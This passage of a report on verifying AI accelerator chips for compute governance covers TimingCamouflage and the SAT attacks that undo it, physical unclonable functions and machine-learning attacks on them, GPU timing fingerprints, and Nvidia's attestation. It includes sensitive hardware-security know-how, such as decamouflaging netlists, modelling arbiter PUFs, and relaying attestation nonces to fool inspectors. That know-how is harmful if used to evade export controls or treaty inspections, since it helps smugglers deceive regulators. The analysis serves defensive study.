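An ordinary SAT attack is not enough to undo TimingCamouflage. According to Mittu, a copier could use one to find which paths carry two waves, by treating each path as a yes-or-no unknown. But the copier also needs to know where on the path the flip-flop was, because its position can change a gate's output. If it came before the gate, the gate combines an old value from the path with a new value on its other input. If it came after the gate, the gate combines two old values.

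Two attacks published in 2018 are called TimingSAT. One, "TimingSAT: Timing Profile Embedded SAT Attack" by Chakraborty, Liu and Srivastava, targets delay locking, in which a secret key determines whether paths meet their timing limits. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of attacks that assume full access to the scan chain.

*TimingSAT: Decamouflaging Timing-based Logic Obfuscation* (2018), by Li, Shamsi, Jin and Pan, presents the attack on TimingCamouflage. Pan also co-wrote the original TimingCamouflage paper, and Li later co-wrote TimingCamouflage+.

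Li and colleagues turn the question about timing into one about logic. Wherever a flip-flop might be missing, the copier adds a flip-flop and a switch to a computer model of the netlist. Each switch is controlled by an unknown bit, which is 1 if the flip-flop is in the path and 0 if it is bypassed. Finding these bits is like finding the key of a locked circuit, so the copier can run an ordinary SAT attack, comparing the model with a working chip. The bits that turn out to be 1 show where to put the flip-flops back. Mittu explains that if the copier cannot set some flip-flops directly, the copier can "unroll" the circuit by writing out its logic for several successive clock periods and treating the result as one large circuit.

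Li and colleagues report a formal proof that the recovered circuit is correct and experiments in which the attack was effective. They acknowledge that the direct version scales poorly to larger problems, so they add a simplification step to speed it up.

#### The attack on TimingCamouflage+

Mittu's 2021 thesis, later published with Liu and Srivastava as *TimingCamouflage+ Decamouflaged* (2023), extends the attack to wave-pipelining false paths, the two-wave paths that seem unable to carry a signal. The 2018 design already included these paths, although the thesis presents them as the new feature meant to make TimingCamouflage+ secure. This discrepancy does not affect the attack.

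Mittu rewrites each of these paths as an equivalent circuit in which the signal can visibly get through. In the s298 example, where the signal v₂ feeds both an AND gate and a later OR gate, the output depends on two values of v₂: the value when the wave passed the AND gate, and the value when it reaches the OR gate. If the path contains no other gates, there are three cases:

| v₂ at the AND gate (earlier) | v₂ at the OR gate (now) | Output |
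|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | The value that entered the path earlier |

A multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several inputs, can reproduce this table by using the two values of v₂ to select the input. In the rewritten netlist, the path goes through the multiplexer and no longer looks false. It is now an ordinary two-wave path, so the copier can use TimingSAT to find its missing flip-flop.

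Mittu's software finds the paths by tracing backwards from each flip-flop and circuit output. It looks for an AND gate and an OR gate that lie on one path and share an input, then estimates how long the shared signal takes to reach the end of the path. If the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the delay exceeds one clock period, the software treats the path as a two-wave path. A wrong guess does little harm, because TimingSAT would find no missing flip-flop there. The copier therefore doesn't need the precise delay estimates that the gray region was meant to make impossible.

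The evidence that the whole attack works is thin. Mittu ran the rewriting step on five ISCAS89 circuits and found it fast enough to be practical. Its running time depended more on the number of false paths than on the size of the circuit. But the only demonstration that a rewritten circuit behaves like the camouflaged one covers a single path in s27, the smallest circuit in the collection, with about ten gates. Mittu does not describe running TimingSAT on a rewritten circuit and recovering the original design. The software also handles only pairs of one AND gate and one OR gate, although two gates of the same type can block a path if the shared signal is inverted before one of them.

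Larger circuits could be much harder. Mittu's approach could treat a great many of the 728,262 suspicious ordinary false paths in s13207 as two-wave paths. But many paths share the same controlling signals, so the work may grow more slowly than the number of paths. Mittu's tests are too small to show whether larger circuits are much harder.

Rewriting the netlist also changes only the copier's model. To run the SAT attack, the copier still has to make v₂ switch from 1 to 0 between two ticks on the real chip and observe the result. This may not require the drastic changes to test equipment that Zhang and colleagues expected. In one common type of delay test, engineers load a state through the scan chain, run the chip for two ticks at full speed and read the result. A copier could look for a starting state that makes v₂ switch at the right moment.

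Without access to the scan chain, a copier can only apply ordinary inputs and watch ordinary outputs. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind that failed on fairly large circuits, even with fewer unknowns than TimingCamouflage+ would create. They also suggest encrypting the scan chain or adding a form of logic locking that resists SAT attacks. Both suggestions predate Mittu's thesis, but they might still help against the attack it describes. Mittu instead proposes looking for a way to hide timing that does not rely on false paths.

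A copier might still be unable to undo hidden timing in a large chip with a well-protected scan chain, but the published attacks make this doubtful for small circuits with an open scan chain. An accelerator's size may offer less protection than it seems to, because a chip like the H100 contains more than a hundred copies of the same processing block. If the hidden paths were in that block, the copier would have to solve it only once.

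### What a verifier could observe

The simplest test is to run calculations on the chip at normal speed and check the answers, which would expose a careless clone. If the hidden paths are in the circuits that multiply numbers, the clone will fail as soon as someone uses it for ordinary work, so no special test is needed. If they are in a function that AI software rarely uses, a special test could reveal a clone that otherwise seems to work. But that clone would still be good enough to train a model, so hidden timing would do little to discourage the copier.

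A verifier could learn more by slowing the clock. At a fixed voltage, a genuine chip with the 1.21 ns path should begin to give wrong answers at some speed between 0.98 and 0.72 GHz, depending on how fast its gates are, while a clone with its flip-flops restored would keep working. The verifier would need to control the clock and the voltage. In a data centre, the operator's software and the chip's firmware control both, and the operator is usually the prover.

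A verifier could also measure path delays directly through the scan chain. But a SAT attacker wants the same access, so the manufacturer has good reason to lock the scan chain before selling the chip. Opening it for inspectors would make the hidden paths easier to find.

### How a cheat could pass

In a remote test, the verifier sends inputs over a network and receives outputs. Every genuine chip of the same model gives the same correct outputs, so a prover with a clone can forward the inputs to one genuine chip elsewhere and return its answers. If the verifier has used the inputs before, the prover can look up the answers.

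A copier who has found the hidden paths can also fake the slow-clock test by leaving out the flip-flops, as the original designer did, and giving those paths delays of between one and two clock periods. The clone would then fail at low clock speeds, as genuine chips do. It wouldn't have to fail at exactly the same speed as any particular genuine chip, because that speed varies from chip to chip.

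Hidden timing is in effect one secret that every chip of a given model shares. If an engineer leaks the list of missing flip-flops, or a laboratory recovers it from one chip, anyone who gets the list can make clones that pass. The manufacturer cannot change the secret in chips it has already sold. Changing it in new chips would mean redesigning the affected blocks and paying for new masks, and verifiers would still have to accept the older chips. If each chip held its own secret, a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip.

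Using the secret for authentication would also expose it to more people. To choose a revealing test, an inspector has to know which calculations depend on the hidden paths, or get a list of test inputs from someone who does. The prover sees each input when the inspector uses it.

The foundry doesn't need a leak to find the two-wave paths. It has the layout file and knows its own process, so it can probably estimate delays to within less than 17%, the point at which the designer's window closes in the worked example. It could then find the paths with ordinary timing software.

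### Who would make a clone

Even a test that nobody could fake would catch only some of the chips that worry buyers and governments. The table shows what it would find, assuming the genuine model has hidden timing.

| Chip that the verifier tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Genuine chip that someone has smuggled | Pass |
| Used chip sold as new | Pass |
| Extra chip from the real foundry | Pass |
| Genuine chip with changed firmware | Pass |
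| Cheaper model with a false label | Fail, unless it has the same hidden paths |
| Clone by a copier who missed the hidden timing | Fail |
| Clone by a copier who found and reproduced it | Pass |

The test would be most useful against careless clones, which are an unlikely threat for advanced accelerators. A copier would have to identify nearly all of an H100's 80 billion transistors and trace the connections in many layers of wiring before hidden timing became an obstacle.

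The copier would then need a factory, and the design may not fit on a single piece of silicon made with older manufacturing technology. Nvidia's A100, one generation older than the H100, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres of silicon. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would take up about 1,220 square millimetres, but the machines that print advanced chips can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. The copier would have to divide the design between two pieces of silicon, which would require substantial new engineering.

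Few companies can make chips as dense as the H100, and one of them, TSMC, already makes the H100 for Nvidia. An organisation with access to such a factory and enough skilled engineers to reconstruct the design could probably develop its own accelerator, as Huawei has done in China. It would then understand its product and could improve it, whereas the H100 might be out of date before a clone was ready.

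A clone would also be an expensive way to get round most rules. Clones that a country made for its own use would never pass through another country's export checks. Under a treaty that limited accelerators, the country would have more reason to hide them than to declare them as genuine Nvidia chips. A cheater might want a working clone to leave in a server while the registered chip went elsewhere, but a cheaper accelerator with a false label might serve the same purpose. An inspector could expose that substitute by measuring its speed and memory.

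Hidden timing would make more sense for simpler chips in the same server, such as those that control power or manage the board. Many factories can make such chips, and a counterfeiter could realistically reconstruct one. Some also run at a steady clock speed, which would remove one of the main difficulties of using the method in an accelerator.

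## Recognising a chip by its physical variation and behaviour

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can distinguish two chips of the same model, which hidden timing cannot do. It converts small, random manufacturing differences between transistors into bits. These differences affect how fast signals travel and which state a finely balanced circuit settles into. *Physical Layer Security* (2020) explains that *unclonable* means that even repeating the exact manufacturing process cannot reproduce them. A register of PUF responses could therefore expose chips from an extra production run.

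### Start-up values in memory

The fast memory inside a chip stores each bit in a cell, a loop of two inverters (gates that output the opposite of their input). The loop has two stable states, which represent 0 and 1. When the power comes on, it settles into one of them, and a slight mismatch between the inverters usually determines which. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, but in a few the inverters are so evenly matched that the starting value is random.

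To enrol a chip, the manufacturer switches it on several times before sale and records each cell's most common start-up value. Later, a verifier names a block of cells (the challenge). The chip restarts and returns their values (the response), and the verifier counts how many differ from the record. An accelerator has tens of megabytes of this kind of memory, but the manufacturer would have to reserve part of it and provide a way to read it before other data overwrites the start-up values.

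A memory PUF has a small, fixed set of responses, so anyone who reads the whole block once can answer every later challenge. Designers therefore usually keep the response inside the chip and use it to produce a key.

### A race between two signals

An arbiter PUF sends a signal down two paths designed to be equally long, each divided into stages (64, for example). At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the two signals stay on their own paths or swap. A small circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs 1 if the signal on the upper path arrives first and 0 otherwise. The output therefore depends on both the challenge and the chip's own delays. A ring-oscillator PUF also relies on delays, but it compares the speeds of loops of gates in which a signal circulates continuously.

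With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, too many to record. The manufacturer enrols the chip with a few thousand of them, and the verifier uses each one only once, so a prover cannot replay an old answer. The review *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) calls designs with very many challenges strong PUFs. Memory PUFs are usually called weak PUFs.

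### Uniqueness and reliability

Suppose a chip's enrolled response is 10110010 and its response a month later is 10110110. They differ in one position out of eight, or 12.5%. If another chip returns 00100111 for the same challenge, its response differs from the enrolled one in four positions, or 50%, the average for two random strings.

The number of positions in which two responses differ is their Hamming distance, HD. Uniqueness, U, is the average distance between the responses of different chips to the same challenge. For k chips with n-bit responses R₁ to R_k:

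U = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ HD(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) / n, summed over all pairs of chips

The ideal value is 50%. A higher value would mean that chips tend to give opposite answers, which would make them easier to predict.

Reliability, S, measures how well one chip repeats itself. If chip i has the enrolled response Rᵢ and later gives m further responses Rᵢ,₁ to Rᵢ,ₘ to the same challenge:

Sᵢ = 1 − (1/m) × Σ HD(Rᵢ, Rᵢ,ₜ) / n, summed over the m responses

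The ideal reliability is 100%. Heat slows both paths of an arbiter PUF, so much of its effect on the race between them cancels out, but it can still change the winner when the race is close. A reliability figure is therefore of little use without the temperatures, voltages and chip age at which it was measured.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Since a genuine chip makes some errors, the verifier has to accept responses that are only close to the enrolled one. An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose a response has 64 bits, and each bit of a different chip's response matches with probability one half. Each bit of the genuine chip's response is wrong with probability 5%, or 10% if the chip is hot or old. The verifier accepts up to t wrong bits. The chance of accepting the wrong chip is

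Σ C(64, d) / 2⁶⁴, summed from d = 0 to t

where C(64, d) is the number of ways to choose d positions out of 64. The chance of rejecting the genuine chip, at an error rate of p, is

Σ C(64, d) × pᵈ × (1 − p)⁶⁴⁻ᵈ, summed from d = t + 1 to 64

| Wrong bits allowed, t | Different chip accepted | Genuine chip rejected (5% errors) | Genuine chip rejected (10% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 19 |
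| 12 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 16 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 7,400 |

If the verifier allows 12 wrong bits, the wrong chip has a 1 in 4.4 million chance of passing as a particular registered unit. If the verifier instead searches a register of a million chips for any match, an unregistered chip has about a 20% chance of matching one. Longer responses solve this problem if the bits are independent. If the layout makes 1 more likely than 0 in the same places on every chip, false acceptances will be more common than calculated.

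### Rebuilding a key

A cryptographic key must be exactly right, so a chip that derives one from a PUF must first correct the errors in the PUF's output. Suppose one bit of the key is 1. At enrolment, the manufacturer repeats it five times, as 11111, and combines it with the start-up values of five cells, say 10110, by writing 1 wherever the two strings differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data, which the chip can store openly. Later the third cell starts with the wrong value, and the chip reads 10010. It combines this with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the right key bit.

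If the start-up values are random, the helper data reveals nothing about the key. With five cells per bit and a 5% error rate, at least one bit of a 128-bit key would be wrong about 14% of the time, which is too often. Using eleven cells per bit reduces this to about 1 in 1,350 but takes 1,408 cells. Practical designs use more efficient codes.

A chip of this kind keeps its PUF response internal and proves its identity with ordinary cryptography, as it would with a key stored in memory. Because the secret exists only while the chip is running, an attacker who opens the chip with the power off will not find a stored key. An attacker who can probe the running chip, or exploit a firmware flaw that leaks the key, can still impersonate it.

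### Learning a PUF from its responses

Strong PUFs do reveal their responses, and an attacker can try to predict new ones from those already seen. An arbiter PUF is especially easy to predict because the delays simply add up. Whenever the two signals swap paths, the lead built up so far changes sides. If c₁ to c₆₄ are the bits of the challenge, with 1 meaning swap, the final time difference is approximately

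D = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₆₄φ₆₄ + w₆₅

where φᵢ is +1 if the number of swaps from stage i onwards is even and −1 if it is odd. The weights w depend only on the chip's delays, and the sign of D gives the response. The attacker therefore has to learn just 65 numbers to predict the answers to all 2⁶⁴ challenges. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, can do this by adjusting the weights until they reproduce the known responses.

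The usual remedy is to give the same challenge to several arbiter chains and output 1 if an odd number of them output 1. This is called an XOR arbiter PUF. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reports how well logistic regression learns such designs:

| Chains | Responses used for training | Prediction accuracy | Training time | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
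| 6 | 2.5 million | 98% | 2 minutes | 90% |
| 7 | 10 million | 98% | 30 minutes | 90% |
| 8 | 40 million | 96% | 1 hour | 90% |
| 9 | 100 million | No usable model | 48 hours | 0% |

In a second series of tests, the attack needed 35 million responses for six chains and failed against seven even with 40 million. These failures involved one method and a limited amount of data, so they don't prove that the larger designs are safe.

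A model with 98% accuracy gets about 1.3 bits wrong in a 64-bit response. The genuine chip in the earlier example gets 3.2 wrong on average, so the forgery would pass more often than the genuine chip.

Adding chains also adds errors. If each chain gives a wrong bit 5% of the time, the combined output is wrong about 23% of the time with six chains and 31% with nine. A verifier would need much longer responses to tell the genuine chip from a random one.

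Newer designs are meant to complicate the simple relationship between challenge and response. One gives each chain a different version of the challenge. Another, the interpose PUF, inserts the output of one group of chains into the challenge for a second group. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes attacks on XOR and interpose PUFs in which the attacker chooses the challenges, changing one or two bits at a time and checking whether the response flips. Models of XOR PUFs were still accurate with two-bit changes, though less so than with one-bit changes. The chip could block a challenge after its first use, but according to the paper it would also have to block the neighbouring ones, and a 64-bit challenge has 2,016 neighbours that differ from it in two bits.

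These attacks are a particular concern in compute governance because the prover usually owns the chip and can query it for months, unless the hardware limits the number of responses. Strong PUFs appeal to makers of tiny devices that have little room for cryptographic circuits. An accelerator can easily fit those circuits, so a PUF that only generates a key seems the better choice.

### Rounding errors

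Many accelerators already in use lack a PUF that an outside verifier can query, so researchers have looked for fingerprints in the chips' ordinary behaviour. *CPU-Auth* (2026) judges fingerprints by their uniqueness and stability, much as PUF designers do.

A chip might be recognised by how it rounds. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it drops the 0.4 each time, but calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. GPUs differ in how they group such additions and in how many bits they keep. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments in which Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 kept 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively while adding products.

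In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues used such differences to identify the hardware behind an AI service. (This is not the Zhang who wrote TimingCamouflage.) They sent 256 requests to a known language model and trained a classifier on the probabilities it returned. The classifier had to choose among 18 combinations of three GPU models (A100, A6000 and L40S), two number formats (BF16 and FP16) and three software variants. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It made no errors with BF16 but was right only 64% to 74% of the time with FP16. In a more realistic test with 16 combinations of L40 and A40 cards, number formats and software settings, accuracy was 99.1%.

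The method could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which have the same type of arithmetic units. Changing the number of requests the GPU handled at once also changed the results. A verifier therefore has to know a lot about the software before attributing a difference in results to the chip.

Rounding cannot identify an individual card. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that different cards of the same model gave bit-identical results when the software and settings matched. Minor firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the mathematical software changed intermediate results by 1% to 5%.

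Software can also fake the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces the matrix arithmetic of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) presents similar models, refined until they matched real GPUs on ten million random inputs. Cankaya emulated the L40, L40S, A100 and H100, and ran a complete language model this way. A correct result therefore shows only that the computation followed the rounding rules of a particular GPU model. A short deadline should expose emulation on an ordinary processor, but emulation on another accelerator might be much faster.

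### Timing differences between units

Execution time can reveal more than rounding because it depends on physical details of the chip. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) timed a slow drawing task on one part of a GPU at a time. Working through a web browser, they could distinguish computers with identical hardware and software. In data from over 2,500 devices, adding this timing fingerprint to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. This suggests that the timing differences persist for some time, although the tracking method also used other information about the browser.

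Research from 2026 applies timing to data-centre GPUs. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured how long each of the L40's 142 processing blocks takes to read from a shared memory called the L2 cache. The time ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on which block read which part of the cache. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used similar measurements to reveal the layout of a GPU's memory system. The H200's blocks fell into two groups of 66, and reads across the divide took 31 cycles longer, while the V100 had no such divide.

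In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) made a GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the blocks reach the counter varies between chips. The verifier supplies a random seed that determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

| | GPUs | Accuracy | Stability tests | What it establishes |
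|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpay and Başaran | Two L40s | 100% | One hour at full load, 63 °C | The unit, but only between two cards |
| Tee and Happel | 24 H200s | 98.8% from one run, 100% from the better of two | Ten runs per chip and seed; temperature changes, ageing and power cycling untested | The unit, among 24 registered cards |
| Alpay and Alpay | Five GPUs, all different models | 100% between two of them | Six hours at full load on one RTX 5090, 62 °C | The model |

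The two L40s had almost the same average reading time, so they differed in the pattern across the chip. Part of that pattern may come from the blocks that Nvidia switches off. A full chip of this type has 144 blocks and an L40 uses 142 of them, which leaves only 10,296 possible pairs to switch off. If nothing else distinguished the cards and every pair were equally likely, a group of about 120 cards would have an even chance of containing two with the same pattern. Alpay and Başaran think random manufacturing variation also contributes, but measuring how much would take many more cards. The two L40s also ran different drivers, and the paper reports no test of one card before and after a driver change.

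The hour at full load barely changed the pattern of average times, but it did change finer details. A classifier trained on an idle L40 to recognise individual blocks was right only 8.5% of the time under load, compared with 91.4% after retraining. A register would therefore need measurements taken under several operating conditions.

A fixed timing map has the same weakness as a memory PUF, because a prover can record it once and replay it whenever a verifier asks. Asking about new memory addresses may not help much, since Alpay and Başaran explained 87% of the variation in timing by adding one number for the processing block to one for the part of the cache.

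The seeds in Tee and Happel's method prevent simple replay, but nobody has yet shown that a prover couldn't learn to predict the results, as attackers have done with arbiter PUFs. Enrolling a GPU with eight runs for each of 100 seeds would take almost 40 minutes, at about 2.9 seconds per run. The accuracy figures come from a test that matched each new fingerprint to the closest registered one. Every GPU tested was already registered, so the figures don't show how often an unregistered H200 would pass as a registered one.

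The long run time is a problem if the verifier also wants to infer the chip's location from its response time. A prover who made the function 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, and could then move the chip roughly 2,900 kilometres further away without replying any later.

### Power use

Chips also differ slightly in the voltage they need and the speeds they can sustain. *CPU-Auth* proposes identifying processors by how they adjust voltage and clock frequency, but it concerns ordinary processors, so it does not show that the method can identify an accelerator's model or the individual unit. A remote verifier would also have to rely on readings from sensors on the accelerator's board, which pass through software that the prover may control.

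### Performance challenges

A performance challenge gives a chip a task that a weaker one could not complete in time. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested several such tasks on T4 and H100 GPUs in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). They mainly wanted to detect how heavily a GPU was being used, but the same tasks can check its capabilities.

In one task, the H100 multiplied matrices of 32,768 by 32,768 numbers. To check that A × B = C without repeating the work, the verifier multiplies B by a random column of numbers, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times the same column. Each check has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong answer, so five checks let a wrong answer through at most 1 time in 32. The five checks together take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the original multiplication.

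The GPU had to keep trying new inputs until a result met a random condition, so the solution time varied widely and followed an exponential distribution. A single puzzle is therefore a poor test, and the verifier has to average over many. If the deadline is three times an H100's average time, an H100 will miss it about 5% of the time, while a chip a third as fast will meet it 63% of the time. A prover can also divide the search among several weaker chips. By Nvidia's advertised peak rates for this kind of arithmetic, four A100s are faster than one H100.

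Another task tested memory. Monfared and colleagues filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asked for a calculation that needed scattered pieces of it. When the data was in the server's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. The difference was clear across 550 measurements, but the paper gives no rates of false acceptance or rejection. A test like this could distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which round numbers identically but have 48 and 11 gigabytes of memory.

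Passing these tests shows that the prover has access to enough speed or fast memory, but it doesn't identify the chip's model or the individual unit. Some timing tests even require the verifier to know the model beforehand. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) had an A100 calculate a checksum of its own program. The checksum was designed so that tampering would change the result or delay it. To set the deadline, the verifier must know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and must run on the same machine.

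Performance challenges also establish only a chip's minimum performance. They can expose a cheap chip labelled as a more expensive one, but a smuggler can disguise an H100 as a weaker accelerator by delaying its responses and leaving some of its memory unused, so such tests would do little against smuggling.

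## Keys, certificates and remote attestation

Current data-centre accelerators are authenticated with a secret key rather than by measuring variations in the silicon. The manufacturer puts a different secret key, the device key, in each chip and issues a certificate for it. The chip can then sign a statement about its identity and firmware, which a verifier can check remotely. Nvidia offers this kind of attestation on its Hopper-generation H100. The process for a single GPU is identical on the newer Blackwell generation, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises device attestation for the next generation, Rubin.

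Much of the design is secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works on the H100 from patents, published code and messages they intercepted between the chip and its driver, the software a computer uses to control a GPU.

### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. In the widely used elliptic-curve systems, the private key is a very large random number, d, and the public key is a point on a curve, Q = d × G. Here G is a fixed, publicly known point, and d × G means G added to itself d times under a special rule for adding points on the curve. A computer can calculate Q from d in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to get d from Q with today's computers. Whoever holds d can sign a message, and anyone with Q can check that the signature matches the message.

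Attestation also uses hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. The hash of a piece of firmware or a hardware setting is called a measurement.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so someone has to issue a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The issuer's own key usually has a certificate from a higher-level issuer. This chain of certificates ends in a root certificate, which the verifier must already have from a source it trusts.

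### From the factory to start-up

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company stores a private signing key in each Blackwell GPU's fuses during manufacture, and no software, firmware or host computer can read it. Fuses are tiny elements that can be programmed only once. Gu and colleagues describe a device identity key stored in the H100's fuses and a matching certificate signed by one of Nvidia's certificate authorities.

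When the GPU starts, it first runs a small program from read-only memory. This program and the fused key are the core of the chip's root of trust. In a process called secure boot, the program checks that Nvidia signed the next piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the piece after it.

The H100 then derives another key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and the measurements of some of its firmware. In simplified form:

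attestation key = f(fused secret, hash of the firmware)

Here f is a function that nobody can practically reverse. Changing the firmware changes the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate that covers the attestation key and identifies the firmware, so altered firmware cannot simply be passed off as the approved version.

### One exchange

Suppose a regulator wants to check an H100 in a data centre. The regulator's software first collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its device identity key. The driver supplies the other three, for the Nvidia authority that certified the device, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The party being checked may control the driver, so the software discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It then checks the signature on each of the other four certificates against the public key in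 the certificate above it.

Nvidia can revoke a certificate, for instance because a key leaked, but the certificate's signature will still verify. The verifier therefore queries an Nvidia server to check whether each certificate has been revoked. The request includes a random number, which the server repeats in its signed reply. Without this number, a prover could intercept the request and return an old reply from before the revocation.

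Next, the verifier sends the GPU a new random number, called a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs the report with its attestation key. A prover cannot reuse an old report because it contains the wrong nonce, and nonces are long enough that a repeat is practically impossible.

The attestation report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the measurements. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows that anyone can query Nvidia's list of reference-value files, which is arranged by product and version.

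Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the checking software returns. They include whether the nonce and measurements match, the status of each certificate, the hardware model and a device identifier. They also show whether secure boot is on and whether anyone has enabled the debugging functions that engineers use to examine a chip's internal workings.

A genuine GPU can fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty part of their memory, and warns that this changes the measurements and can cause attestation failures with certain driver versions. An inspector who treated every mismatch as tampering would accuse some honest owners.

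A GPU running firmware with a known security flaw can also pass attestation. Chips usually refuse firmware older than a stored minimum version, but Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a flawed release remains usable on any chip whose minimum has not been raised above it. Nvidia's signature on that release is still valid, and so are the reference values unless Nvidia withdraws them. A regulator would therefore need its own list of acceptable versions.

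Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, write that the hardware prevents firmware changes between loading and the next reset. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running firmware may not need to change the code the chip measured.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves only that someone used an unrevoked private key certified by Nvidia to sign the verifier's nonce together with a set of measurements. If the key has never left its chip and the chip works as designed, the verifier can also conclude that a particular GPU started with particular firmware. The table applies this to the cases from earlier sections, assuming that both conditions hold unless otherwise noted.

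| Chip that signs the report | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip that someone has smuggled | Pass | The key and firmware are unchanged |
| Used chip sold as new | Pass | The report does not cover the chip's history |
| Cheaper model with a false label | Pass, but as the cheaper model | The report and certificates identify the real model |
| Genuine chip with changed firmware | Fail | The chip refuses the firmware, or the measurements differ |
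| Extra chip from the real foundry | Fail, if nobody can get a certificate for it | Nvidia has not certified its key |
| Clone | Fail | It has no certified key |
| Genuine design with a hardware Trojan | Pass | The measurements cover firmware and settings, not circuits |

Certificates can expose extra chips, which hidden timing cannot, provided Nvidia controls how many it issues. Suppose a foundry makes 1,100 working chips and reports 1,000. If Nvidia issues only 1,000 certificates, 100 chips will lack one. If the foundry or packaging company can request certificates freely, all 1,100 chips will pass authentication.

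The result also depends on Nvidia's honesty. Nvidia could certify a key that it keeps on an ordinary computer, and that computer could sign valid reports about a GPU that doesn't exist.

### Who else might have the key

A device key identifies one chip only if nobody has a copy. *ZTEE*, by the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, describes the common practice of key injection, in which a machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it into the fuses. Whoever runs the machine can keep a copy. Alternatively, a random number generator inside the chip can create the key, with no circuit that lets the key out. *ZTEE* gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, used in the servers of Apple's Private Cloud Compute service. A key derived from a PUF would also come from inside the chip.

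Nvidia says software cannot read the fused key, but that does not rule out a factory machine having had it, and outsiders can't easily check. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors in the H100 produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents contradict one of its talks. They also scanned the addresses through which a host computer controls the GPU. With Nvidia's protections on, 1,042 locations still returned nonzero values, and most had no public documentation of their purpose.

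Other makers have their own roots of trust. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* compares Nvidia's with Google's Titan, which supports the TPU v5p accelerator, and Microsoft's Cerberus. 

*Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) presents all three as ways to replace assumptions about a machine's software with evidence from its hardware.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, a more open root of trust that any company can build into a data-centre chip. Its circuit description and firmware are public, so outsiders can study how it handles keys. Like the H100, it derives a series of keys from a fused secret and measures firmware along the way. It stores the secret in scrambled form, so reading the fuses is not enough to recover it.

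Caliptra also lets the owner add a random value after delivery. The chip combines this value with the fused secret to derive another identity key. Someone who copied only the fused secret at the factory cannot calculate this key, which protects the owner against a dishonest supplier. It is less useful to a regulator who suspects the owner, because an owner who knows the random value and gets the fused secret from the factory could calculate the key too.

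### When another chip answers

Suppose a data centre operator has declared 1,000 H100s but has sent 100 of them abroad and put replicas in their places. An inspector sends a different nonce to each of the 1,000 positions. Each replica forwards its nonce over the internet to the GPU it replaced and passes back the signed report. All the signatures are valid, and the reports come from 1,000 different registered chips. The inspector has learned that the operator can still reach 1,000 genuine GPUs, but not that they are all in the building.

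In a relay attack, a replica forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns the signed response. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the genuine GPU signs the new number. The operator needs a separate genuine GPU for each replica, since one GPU cannot sign with another's key. A relay therefore suits a smuggler who still controls the diverted chips, or whose customer is willing to keep them connected.

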